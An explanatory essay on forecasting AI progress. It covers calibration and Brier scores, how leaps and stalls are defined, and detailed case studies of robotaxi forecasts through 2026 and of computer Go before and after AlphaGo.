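# Forecasting AI Progress Under Wide Uncertainty: Are Stalls or Sudden Leaps the Better Guide?

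## What does a forecast of AI progress claim, and what do its error bars mean?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of what they will be able to do by a given date. Researchers, investors and governments rely on these forecasts, but some have been too early and others too late. Self-driving taxis came years later than many companies had promised, while the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, years before some experts thought a computer could. Anyone forecasting AI in December 2026 has to decide how much to learn from each case. It helps to first be clear about what a forecast is, because many famous "failed predictions" never had a probability attached, or any rule for telling whether they had come true.

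A complete forecast has four parts: an event, a written rule for deciding whether the event happened (the resolution criteria), a date and a probability. "Self-driving cars are coming soon" has only a vaguely defined event. *Self-driving car bets* (2023), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a more specific forecast. In April 2016, Christiano gave a 60% probability that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. They were not, and Christiano lost about a dozen bets.

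Writing the rule is harder than it looks. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting website Metaculus tell question writers to define their terms, name a reliable data source, settle edge cases beforehand and plan for the source disappearing. They also recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the event happened. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even someone who could see every event of the next century would need a definition of "goal" to answer it.

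Serious AI forecasts also use milestones that are hard to verify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks one called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building highly general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Probably no company will ever face that exact choice, so an outsider would have to infer whether the milestone had been reached. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in a single quarter.

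Careful criteria can also fail. According to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. One of their own questions became unanswerable when a US government shutdown stopped the collection of the data it relied on. Over longer periods, the problems can be subtler. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question that depends on reports from a reputable organization, which then changes its methods or leadership before the resolution date.

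The date someone forecasts also depends on how the question is worded. In 2023 Christiano's median for ten large cities was two and a half years away. Adding the condition that the service cover more than half of each city's commutes made it three and a half. The effect is larger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The forecaster Nuño Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely, and in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* he gives this as one reason the subject is poorly suited to forecasting. During 2026 Metaculus listed a median of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and of November 2030 for the first "general" one, so two people who cite these different dates may not disagree.

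### Dates, medians, intervals and distributions

Suppose someone makes a forecast in December 2026 about an AI agent completing 90% of a fixed set of 200 accounting jobs to a professional standard, as judged by a named testing firm.

| By the end of | Probability that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 30% |
| 2029 | 42% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% |
| 2040 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers every later date and the possibility that the event never happens. This table is a coarse version of the full distribution, which spreads the forecaster's probability over all possible outcomes. The median is the end of 2030, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The error bars are the 80% interval, which runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040 and leaves a 10% chance on each side. Error bars don't have to be symmetric, and these extend three years before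 the median and ten years after it.

A journalist who wants one date could report the median, 2030, or the mode (the single most likely year), 2028, which has 20 points of probability in the table. "AI accountants by 2028" and "AI accountants by 2030" are both fair reports of the same forecast, but each leaves out most of it. Readers who remember "2030" will think progress leapt if the event comes in 2028 and stalled if it comes in 2035, even though both dates are well inside the error bars.

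This confusion happens in practice. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches general human ability in 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that several newspapers later compared its old most likely year with a new median. Some of the delay they reported therefore came from switching statistics. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

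Intervals cause similar confusion when their percentage is omitted. Metaculus printed a range from September 2026 to November 2029 beside its September 2027 median for weakly general AI. An earlier snapshot of the question page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), labels the two ends as quartiles. The range is therefore a 50% interval, though a reader used to scientific papers might take it for a 90% or 95% one. The site's forecasters collectively gave even odds that the true date would fall outside it. In the earlier snapshot, they also put a 2.2% probability on dates after the year 2200, which a range between quartiles doesn't show.

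### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome cannot refute a probability unless the probability was 0 or 100%. Christiano's forecast of 60% implied a 40% chance of what actually happened. Readers can check a forecaster's calibration over a run of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about 80% of the 80% intervals contain the outcome. If only 50% do, the intervals are too narrow.

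The standard way of scoring such forecasts comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they put it below 20%. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

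Calibration alone is cheap, however. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything about tomorrow. The Brier score rewards calibration and also the ability to tell cases apart. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are twice as large.)

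Christiano's forecast scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. In 2023, Christiano thought 30–40% would have been a better forecast given the evidence of 2016, and 30% would have scored 0.3² = 0.09. If the ten cities had arrived on time, the 60% forecast would have scored better than the 30% one, at 0.16 against 0.49. A forecast of 10% would have scored best on the actual outcome, at 0.01, yet Christiano considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. That view is coherent because a single forecast's score reflects both judgment and luck, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

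The score has one very useful property, which is that exaggeration does not pay. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and this is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects 0.21. Someone who believes 30% but announces "it won't happen" expects 0.30. Brier's advice to a forecaster with no skill at all followed the same logic: state the long-run frequency, and don't simply call the most common outcome every time.

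Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, because each question has only one outcome. If 70% is right, a forecaster who keeps saying 60% scores only 0.01 worse per question on average. By a rough calculation, it takes more than 300 independent questions to distinguish that difference from chance (at two standard errors), and there aren't hundreds of independent AI milestones to ask about. Questions about the distant future also take years to resolve, as Sempere notes, so forecasters get little practice on the questions that matter most.

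Rare events make this worse. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Forecasters who always say 0% will have the better record until it strikes, typically for decades. If it strikes after 49 quiet years, the forecaster who said 2% every year has a total Brier score of 0.98, and the one who said 0% has 1.00 (lower is better). After fifty years, the forecaster who was right about the risk leads by only 0.02. Likewise, a good record built in calm years is weak evidence about whether a forecaster has allowed enough for sudden jumps in AI ability.

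### Stalls and leaps

A leap is a jump in a measured quantity to well above its earlier trend. A stall is a long period in which a measured ability, or its use, falls well behind its earlier trend or expected date. Both words describe a gap between what happened and what somebody had reason to expect.

AI Impacts, a research group that studied leaps in the history of technology, measures a leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that starts at 600 units and grows by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the leap is worth 95 years. The group calls a leap substantial if it is worth at least ten years and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It does not count a century without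 progress followed by a sudden century's worth of progress as a leap, because the quantity has only returned to its earlier trend.

All of this depends on which trend the forecaster chooses, and past data don't settle that choice. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far bigger than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, by a steady percentage each year, but 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend is a hyperbolic curve, in which the percentage itself keeps rising.

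The choice of past trend can even determine whether the same progress counts as a leap or a stall. Imagine a test on which the best AI score rose from 10 points in 2010 to 20 in 2020, 40 in 2022 and 56 in 2026. At the 2010s rate of one point a year, the 16 points gained since 2022 are 16 years of progress in four, a leap of 12 years. At the 2020–2022 rate of ten points a year, they are less than two years of progress in four, which is a stall. Both calculations are correct. AI Impacts handles the problem partly by judgment, reserving the word "robust" for leaps that clearly depart from a well-established trend, and some judgment seems unavoidable.

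### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do in tests, and deployment is its regular use in the world. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a third stage, when the effects on jobs, productivity or security become large enough to measure. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

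The gap between stages varies widely. By their account, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. The distinction between stages matters for the driving and Go examples. Christiano's bets were about deployment, which required vehicles, permission and paying passengers in ten cities, while a Go program only had to win a match.

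Forecasts can differ because of how the question is framed, not only because of deployment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for economic deployment in one place and to the framing of the question in another. Framing is the more likely explanation, because both questions asked what machines could feasibly do and told respondents to ignore adoption. A 69-year gap that probably comes from wording is a reason to treat any single survey median with some suspicion.

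### Reference classes, base rates and trends

One way to estimate a probability is to find similar past cases and count how often the event happened. The set of cases is the reference class, and the share in which the event happened is the base rate. Sempere uses the example of someone thinking of founding a startup, who could look up the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends. Each is a legitimate class, but each will give a different number, so much of the forecast depends on which class the forecaster picks. It also depends on how the cases were selected. AI Impacts searched for technologies that seemed likely to have made sudden leaps, so the share of leaps in its collection is roughly an upper bound on the share among technologies generally.

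The other method is trend extrapolation, which measures the past rate of progress and projects it forward. It uses evidence about the technology itself, whereas a base rate uses evidence from other technologies. But a fitted line gives no information about events that haven't yet occurred in the data, such as a break in the trend. To estimate those, a forecaster has to check how often other trends broke, in which direction, and by how much.

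## What went wrong with forecasts of self-driving cars?

Much of today's self-driving technology goes back to contests that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran in the mid-2000s. The 2004 course was 150 miles long. According to a Rockefeller Foundation profile, the best entry, from a Carnegie Mellon team that included the engineer Chris Urmson, drove seven miles before getting stuck in an embankment. In 2009 Google started a secret self-driving project, which Urmson later led and which became the company Waymo. Urmson once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driver's license.

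By the mid-2010s, company leaders were attaching dates to claims of this kind. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes a 2019 article that collected several such predictions by Tesla's Elon Musk, and a later post by Brooks (2020) adds Musk's most famous one. Gizmodo reported one from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and John Zimmer made one for the ride-hailing company Lyft in *The Third Transportation Revolution*.

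| Year | Who | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk, Tesla | Cars with "complete autonomy" | 2017 |
| 2015 | Wang Jin, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 |
| 2016 | Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in fully autonomous cars | 2021 |
| 2017 | Musk, Tesla | Owners can safely sleep in a moving Tesla | about 2019 |
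| 2019 | Musk, Tesla | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

None of these came true on time. Gizmodo's 2021 list of missed predictions also includes Ford's plan for robotaxis without steering wheels and a media forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020.

Five years sounded plausible when Zimmer published his essay. Krisher (2016) reported in *Exec* that Lyft was already testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix with General Motors, and that Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh. But a test fleet was still far from a national service. Lyft's slides, by Castor, forecast one billion autonomous rides a year by 2025. Waymo, by far the largest US operator, completed about 14 million trips in 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*. That is about one seventieth of what Lyft had expected from its own network alone.

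Brooks keeps a slide of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made as of 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the eighteen had happened by then. If the executives were as certain as they sounded, each miss has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. But these misses are much weaker evidence than eighteen independent misses would be, because all the predictions depended on the same technology and one delay was enough to make them all wrong.

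Some public forecasts from the same years were close to what happened. In 2017 Honda expected that by 2020 it would sell a car that could drive itself in limited conditions with a person ready to take over, and it did so about three months late. The same year, the consultancy McKinsey wrote that "level 4" vehicles, which never need a person to take over but drive themselves only in certain areas or weather, would probably appear within five years. McKinsey added that companies would start in small mapped areas and that proving the cars safe might take years.

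### The retreat

In May 2019, according to Brooks, every experimental service on public roads worldwide still had a safety person on board. Uber was far from its goal of one intervention by its safety drivers every 13 miles. Later that year Waymo took the driver out of some cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The service had 1,500 monthly users, all approved by Waymo in advance, and did not run in the rain. Daimler's previous head had said that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in November 2019 the company's new head announced a "reality check" and questioned whether such vehicles would ever earn much money.

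In The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, Urmson, who by then ran the driving startup Aurora, predicted small-scale deployments within five years and then a phase-in "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks focused on the longer period, which he took as a sober estimate for level 5, and argued that artificial general intelligence must be even further away. The full forecast is less gloomy. It also wasn't much of a retreat, because Urmson had described nearly the same two stages in Recode's *Chris Urmson, CEO, Aurora* (2017). Waymo's public service in Phoenix, which opened by 2022, fits the first stage. However, Urmson expected large fleets too soon. In 2018 he spoke of tens of thousands of vehicles around 2020 or 2021, but an outside estimate for August 2025 put Waymo's whole fleet at about 1,800.

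The worst setback came just after August 2023, when California regulators let Waymo and its rival Cruise, a GM subsidiary, charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record* reports that regulators then ordered Cruise to cut its fleet after several collisions. Later that year a Cruise car dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and the company was not entirely open about it. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and ended it in December 2024.

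The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described skeptics as vindicated and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter" might come soon. January 2024 turned out to be a bad time to extrapolate from. Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025, five by the end of that year and fourteen by September 2026.

### Christiano's two forecasts

In 2016, Christiano gave a 60% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023, a much more modest forecast than the executives' promises. His estimate was 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018, so the recorded bets reflect a view he held for only about two years. When the deadline came, only Phoenix clearly qualified. One reader counted eight cities where Cruise was operating or had plans, but most existing services had waiting lists, and some ran only at night.

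Christiano's second forecast, made in 2023, gave a median of two and a half years, or January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Liedtke, 2026) reports that Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on February 24, 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, so the forecast seems to have missed by one month.

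Two points of wording need settling, though. One is whether an invited rider is "a member of the public", because Waymo explained in *Ready to Ride* that it would admit selected riders first in the four new cities. The other is whether a metropolitan area counts as a city, because Orlando has a large metropolitan area but is not one of the 50 largest US cities.

Waymo stopped requiring invitations city by city. Miami and Orlando opened to everyone in April, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). Nashville, which had admitted invited riders since April, followed on June 25, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo announced the same change for Dallas on August 4, for Houston on August 20, and for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14.

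| What counts | Tenth place reached | Years after July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas, invited riders allowed | February 24, 2026 | 2.6 |
| 50 largest cities, invited riders allowed | April 2026 | 2.7 |
| Metropolitan areas, open to anyone | August 20, 2026 | 3.1 |
| 50 largest cities, open to anyone | October 14, 2026 | 3.2 |

The last row is closest to what Christiano wrote, and by that measure the forecast was about eight and a half months too early. Choosing which cities to count still takes some judgment. The row includes Austin and Atlanta, where people book through Uber and may get a human driver instead. It leaves out San Jose, a large city that Waymo covers as part of its San Francisco Bay Area service. Including San Jose would move the date to August 20.

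All four dates fall after the median, but only by one to nine months on a forecast of thirty. The Brier score doesn't measure this closeness, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster claimed to know only the public announcements. One good median could be luck, but this one stayed close even after the collapse of Cruise, one of the two companies that could have made it come true.

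In 2016, Christiano thought the event more likely than not to happen within seven and a quarter years. By the same dates, it took about ten. The harder version of the 2023 forecast, which included the condition about commutes, had a median of about January 2027. Waymo probably won't meet that condition by then in the newer cities, some of which started with service in little more than their central districts.

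### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo reached fourteen cities on September 1, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The headline *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) could easily mislead anyone resolving a forecast, because Waymo was letting people in gradually from a list of tens of thousands (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five of its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

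The best public data on use come from the California regulator, which collects figures from the operators. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which was a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides in the third quarter as a whole fell 3% from the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and did not return to them until the end of July. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California in the third quarter.

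Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told an interviewer in February that the company would pass one million paid US rides a week by the end of 2026. Even if California accounted for only half of Waymo's rides by September, the national total would have been about 715,000. The target therefore looks ambitious, but if Waymo misses it, the delay would be a matter of months, whereas Musk's million robotaxis are six years overdue.

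Waymo's competitors are well behind. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel, but in mid-2026 Brooks still did not consider it really available to the public. Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025 for invited riders only, with a safety person in the front passenger seat. A prediction market on the launch required Tesla to admit all Austin residents, and Fortune (2025) reported that traders put the chance of that happening in July at less than one in three. In October 2025 Musk announced a fleet of 500 in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later the plan was to double a fleet that had started with 30. By March 2026 the service was still only in Austin, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a human backup, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

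### What "self-driving" came to mean

Brooks has scored his January 2018 predictions every year since, and his main complaint is that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. In 2018, he argues, it meant a car that needed no human control, even from a distance, and most people imagined owning one. Today the term refers to taxis that can call a remote worker for help. The worker doesn't steer, but may tell the car which way to go or confirm what its sensors are detecting. Waymo also pays gig workers for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open, which pays around $20.

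On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed that Waymo's cars still depended on people. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to check first. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

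Brooks wrote in January 2026 that outsiders believed the cars needed help every few miles. The regulator's third-quarter data for California show 161,824 remote assistance stops, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, or four for every 100 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving, so the two claims may not describe the same thing. But if the official count is nearly complete, it would be misleading to call these cars remotely supervised taxis. The rate per mile did not improve between the second quarter and the third, which matters for the economics because the number of helpers then has to grow with the miles driven.

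Brooks's definition also affects his own score. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a restricted area, before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", which would make him wrong by at least seven years. He does not count it, because there are humans in the loop and the cars often stop somewhere other than the requested place. Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxed the definition and counted services with remote operators toward another prediction, that it would be 2028 or later before 50 of the 100 biggest US cities had driverless taxis. He will almost certainly be right about that one under either definition. But if he also accepted remote operators for the 2032 prediction, his only remaining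 reason not to count Waymo's service would be where the cars stop.

Most of Brooks's driving predictions also have the form "no earlier than", so no delay can prove them wrong. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not be in ten major cities before 2025, but he would have been equally right if they had arrived in 2060. He was right when it was unfashionable, and his scorecard is good evidence that the executives' dates were too early, but it is weak evidence about how long things take. In mid-2026 he was still saying that Waymo was doubling to ten cities that year, when it was already in eleven.

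A bet on level 5, the strictest definition of self-driving, is still open. In codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer John Carmack bets $10,000 that level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. Waymo's present service would not qualify because it operates only within mapped areas.

### Was the field wildly overoptimistic?

Christiano recalls that most of the people in technology and academia with whom he discussed the 2016 forecast thought even odds were too high, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. On this account, the experts were right and the optimist was an outsider who had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject, whereas the public record suggests that experts were too optimistic. The huge investments don't prove that investors expected quick success, since a modest chance of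 an enormous market can justify a high valuation.

There are reasons to discount this account, starting with the fact that it is one person's recollection of a small group, written seven years later. Also, people who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him, so the bets would have attracted skeptics. But the story doesn't flatter the person telling it, and McKinsey's caution and Urmson's long phase-in show that knowledgeable people were also giving slower schedules in public.

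Both accounts can be true because they describe different speakers and different events. Musk and Zimmer were promoting their companies, which gave them a reason to predict early dates, and they were promising far more than ten cities. An engineer could easily have believed in 2016 that robotaxis would work in a few places by the early 2020s, that ten cities by 2023 was unlikely, and that Lyft's billion rides were unrealistic. The field's spokespeople were overoptimistic, but the engineers whom Christiano asked apparently were not. Insiders are not always the cautious ones in AI more generally. Christiano noted in 2023 that the AI researchers he most respected expected transformative AI sooner than he did, the reverse of the situation in driving.

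### Where the years went

Until about 2022 the delay was mainly technical. Regulation didn't stop Waymo from removing the driver in Chandler in 2019, but the service still couldn't handle rain. Most of the remaining problems occurred in rare situations, so they were slow to find and fix.

After that, the causes are harder to separate. Regulators restricted Cruise because its cars had collided with things and its managers had been less than candid. GM closed it for commercial reasons, but a safer car would have made a better business. The pandemic hurt ride-hailing of every kind, and Christiano considers it a major setback. Money clearly mattered to the recovery. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for its expansion in 2025 and another $16 billion in early 2026. It can now sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there in a few months, but Claims Journal reports that progress is much slower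 where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. This suggests that by 2026 permission and capital were limiting the spread of the service at least as much as how well the cars drove, though the freeway pause showed that the technical work wasn't finished.

The choice of definition explains only a small part of the delay in the ten-city forecast. Even the loosest reading gives a date more than two and a half years after Christiano's original deadline, and the strictest reading adds less than eight months. Definitions matter more for the promises about private cars that drive anywhere. Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends almost entirely on whether driverless taxis count, since people can ride in those in fourteen cities but still can't get a private car that drives anywhere.

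Self-driving cars stalled relative to what company leaders promised, but "stall" fits the measured record less well. Waymo's Chandler service had given about 100,000 rides in total by the end of 2019, and the company now gives more than three times that many in California every week. The industry had no established trend in driverless rides to fall behind, only a set of expected dates that ranged from Musk's 2017 to Urmson's middle of the century. In 2016, an optimistic outsider forecast that robotaxis would arrive in seven years, and they arrived about three years later than that. The miss was serious, but reasonable error bars in 2016 would have included it.

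## How sudden was the computer victory at Go?

Go is the usual example of AI arriving early, but the size of the surprise depends on which forecast and which trend AlphaGo is compared with. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that the win came a decade before many experts had thought it possible. Some experts had expected a much longer wait, but others had predicted five years or less.

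### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, competing to surround territory and capturing each other's stones by enclosing them completely. Most game-playing programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, but Go has far too many to check them all. The AlphaGo team, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 legal moves and 80-move games in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²⁴ of chess.

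No computer can search through all the possibilities in chess or Go. Chess programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions, partly by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight much later in the game, so nobody managed to write a good scoring rule.

The first big advance was Monte Carlo tree search, which uses simulated games instead of a scoring rule. From the current position, the program plays thousands of quick, partly random games to the end and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It stores the results in a tree of moves and sends more of the later simulations down the branches that have won more often, which improves its estimates for the most promising moves.

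Random play proved a useful guide even in a game as subtle as Go. According to *Computer Go*, programs that relied on it first held low dan ranks (the grades of strong amateurs) on the full-sized board in 2009, on an online server called KGS. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Zen, one of the best of these programs, rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. Against professionals, the programs still needed a head start of extra stones on the board. One program beat a professional with seven extra stones in 2010, and by 2013 two programs had beaten professionals of the highest rank with four.

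### What people expected

Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into a probability of winning. If one player has d points more than another, that player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An advantage of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and 400 points means ten in eleven. With a 1,000-point advantage, the stronger player loses about three games in a thousand. One amateur rank on KGS is worth roughly 230 points.

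Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* contains the best measurements of the trend before AlphaGo. Programs had been gaining about one rank a year, though unevenly. In a series of matches against strong young players, the head start that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same over another three-year period.

Several people had also made forecasts. Miles Brundage discussed three of them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the day before the Lee match. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) includes an older one by the astrophysicist Piet Hut.

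| Year | Forecaster | Expected wait for a computer to beat the best humans | Actual wait, to the Lee match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps a hundred years or more | 19 years |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | About ten years | 9 years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Four years | 5 years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | "Maybe ten years" for a win without a head start | 2 years |
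| 2015 | Michael Bowling, a games researcher | Five years at most | 1 year |

Coulom's forecast is famous because few people knew more about computer Go. But he gave it offhand to a Wired journalist and added that he disliked making predictions. Hsu had given much the same answer seven years earlier, when it was nearly right. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, was right too. Brundage also mentions that game-AI experts who met about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

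Yamashita extended the trend and came within a year of the right date, partly by luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks repeating the calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. The original forecast was close because the slowdown and a later leap roughly cancelled out.

One contributor to a 2012 forum thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, recalled that a few years earlier many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall. John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, judged the timing better. In 1997 he bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He beat one 4–0 in 2010 and lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012.

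None of these people seems to have published a probability, so we can't calculate Brier scores for their forecasts. Brundage also knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. The claim that "experts thought it was a decade away" is therefore based on a few quoted experts. Before AlphaGo's win, AI Impacts wrote in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close.

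### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, which learn from examples. A policy network estimates which moves a good player would choose, so the search can ignore most of the 250 possible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can follow fewer lines to the end.

DeepMind trained them in three stages. First, a policy network learned from 30 million positions in KGS games until it could predict a strong human's next move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44%. Next, a copy of this network played against older versions of itself and adjusted its play to win more often. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good tree-search program that simulated 100,000 games per move.

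Finally, the team generated 30 million new positions by having the improved network play against itself, and trained the value network to predict the winners. They took each position from a different game, because a value network trained on complete human games had memorized their outcomes and did much worse on new games.

During play, each simulation works its way down the tree by picking the move with the highest value of

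Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. The search tries a move with a high P early, but as N grows, it keeps choosing the move only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction and the result of one quick game played from there to the end. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

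Both estimates contributed to the program's strength. On a single machine, the full program had a rating of 2,890, compared with 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the quick games.

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games and three of five faster informal ones. The win over Lee came five months later, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 points. Grace suggests 2017 as the date of top human-level play, at least thirty years after programs had passed human beginners.

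### A decade ahead of which trend?

On January 27, 2016, when DeepMind announced the result against Fan Hui, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as a sign that human intelligence might not be very complicated, that current algorithms were getting at something fundamental about it, and that new ideas could produce sudden jumps in ability.

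Yudkowsky attributed the figure of a decade to AlphaGo's creators, but Silver and colleagues had written only that people previously *thought* the feat was at least a decade away. Their statement described expectations. Estimates based on the measured trend differ from that figure and from one another.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer varies. By late 2015 Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, and the AlphaGo team gave it a rating of 1,929. Brundage put Lee's level at around 3,500, about 6.8 ranks above Crazy Stone at 230 points a rank.

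| Trend | Lee's level expected | AlphaGo early by |
|---|---|---|
| One rank a year, starting from Zen's 5 dan in January 2012 | Late 2019 | Nearly 4 years |
| One rank a year, starting from Crazy Stone's 6 dan in October 2015 | 2022 | Over 6 years |
| One rank in almost four years (the pace of 2012–2015), starting from October 2015 | About 2041 | About 25 years |

The first row assumes that the slow progress after 2012 was a temporary stall, and the third assumes that it was the new normal pace. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade falls between the second and third rows. AlphaGo passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial leap only in the third row.

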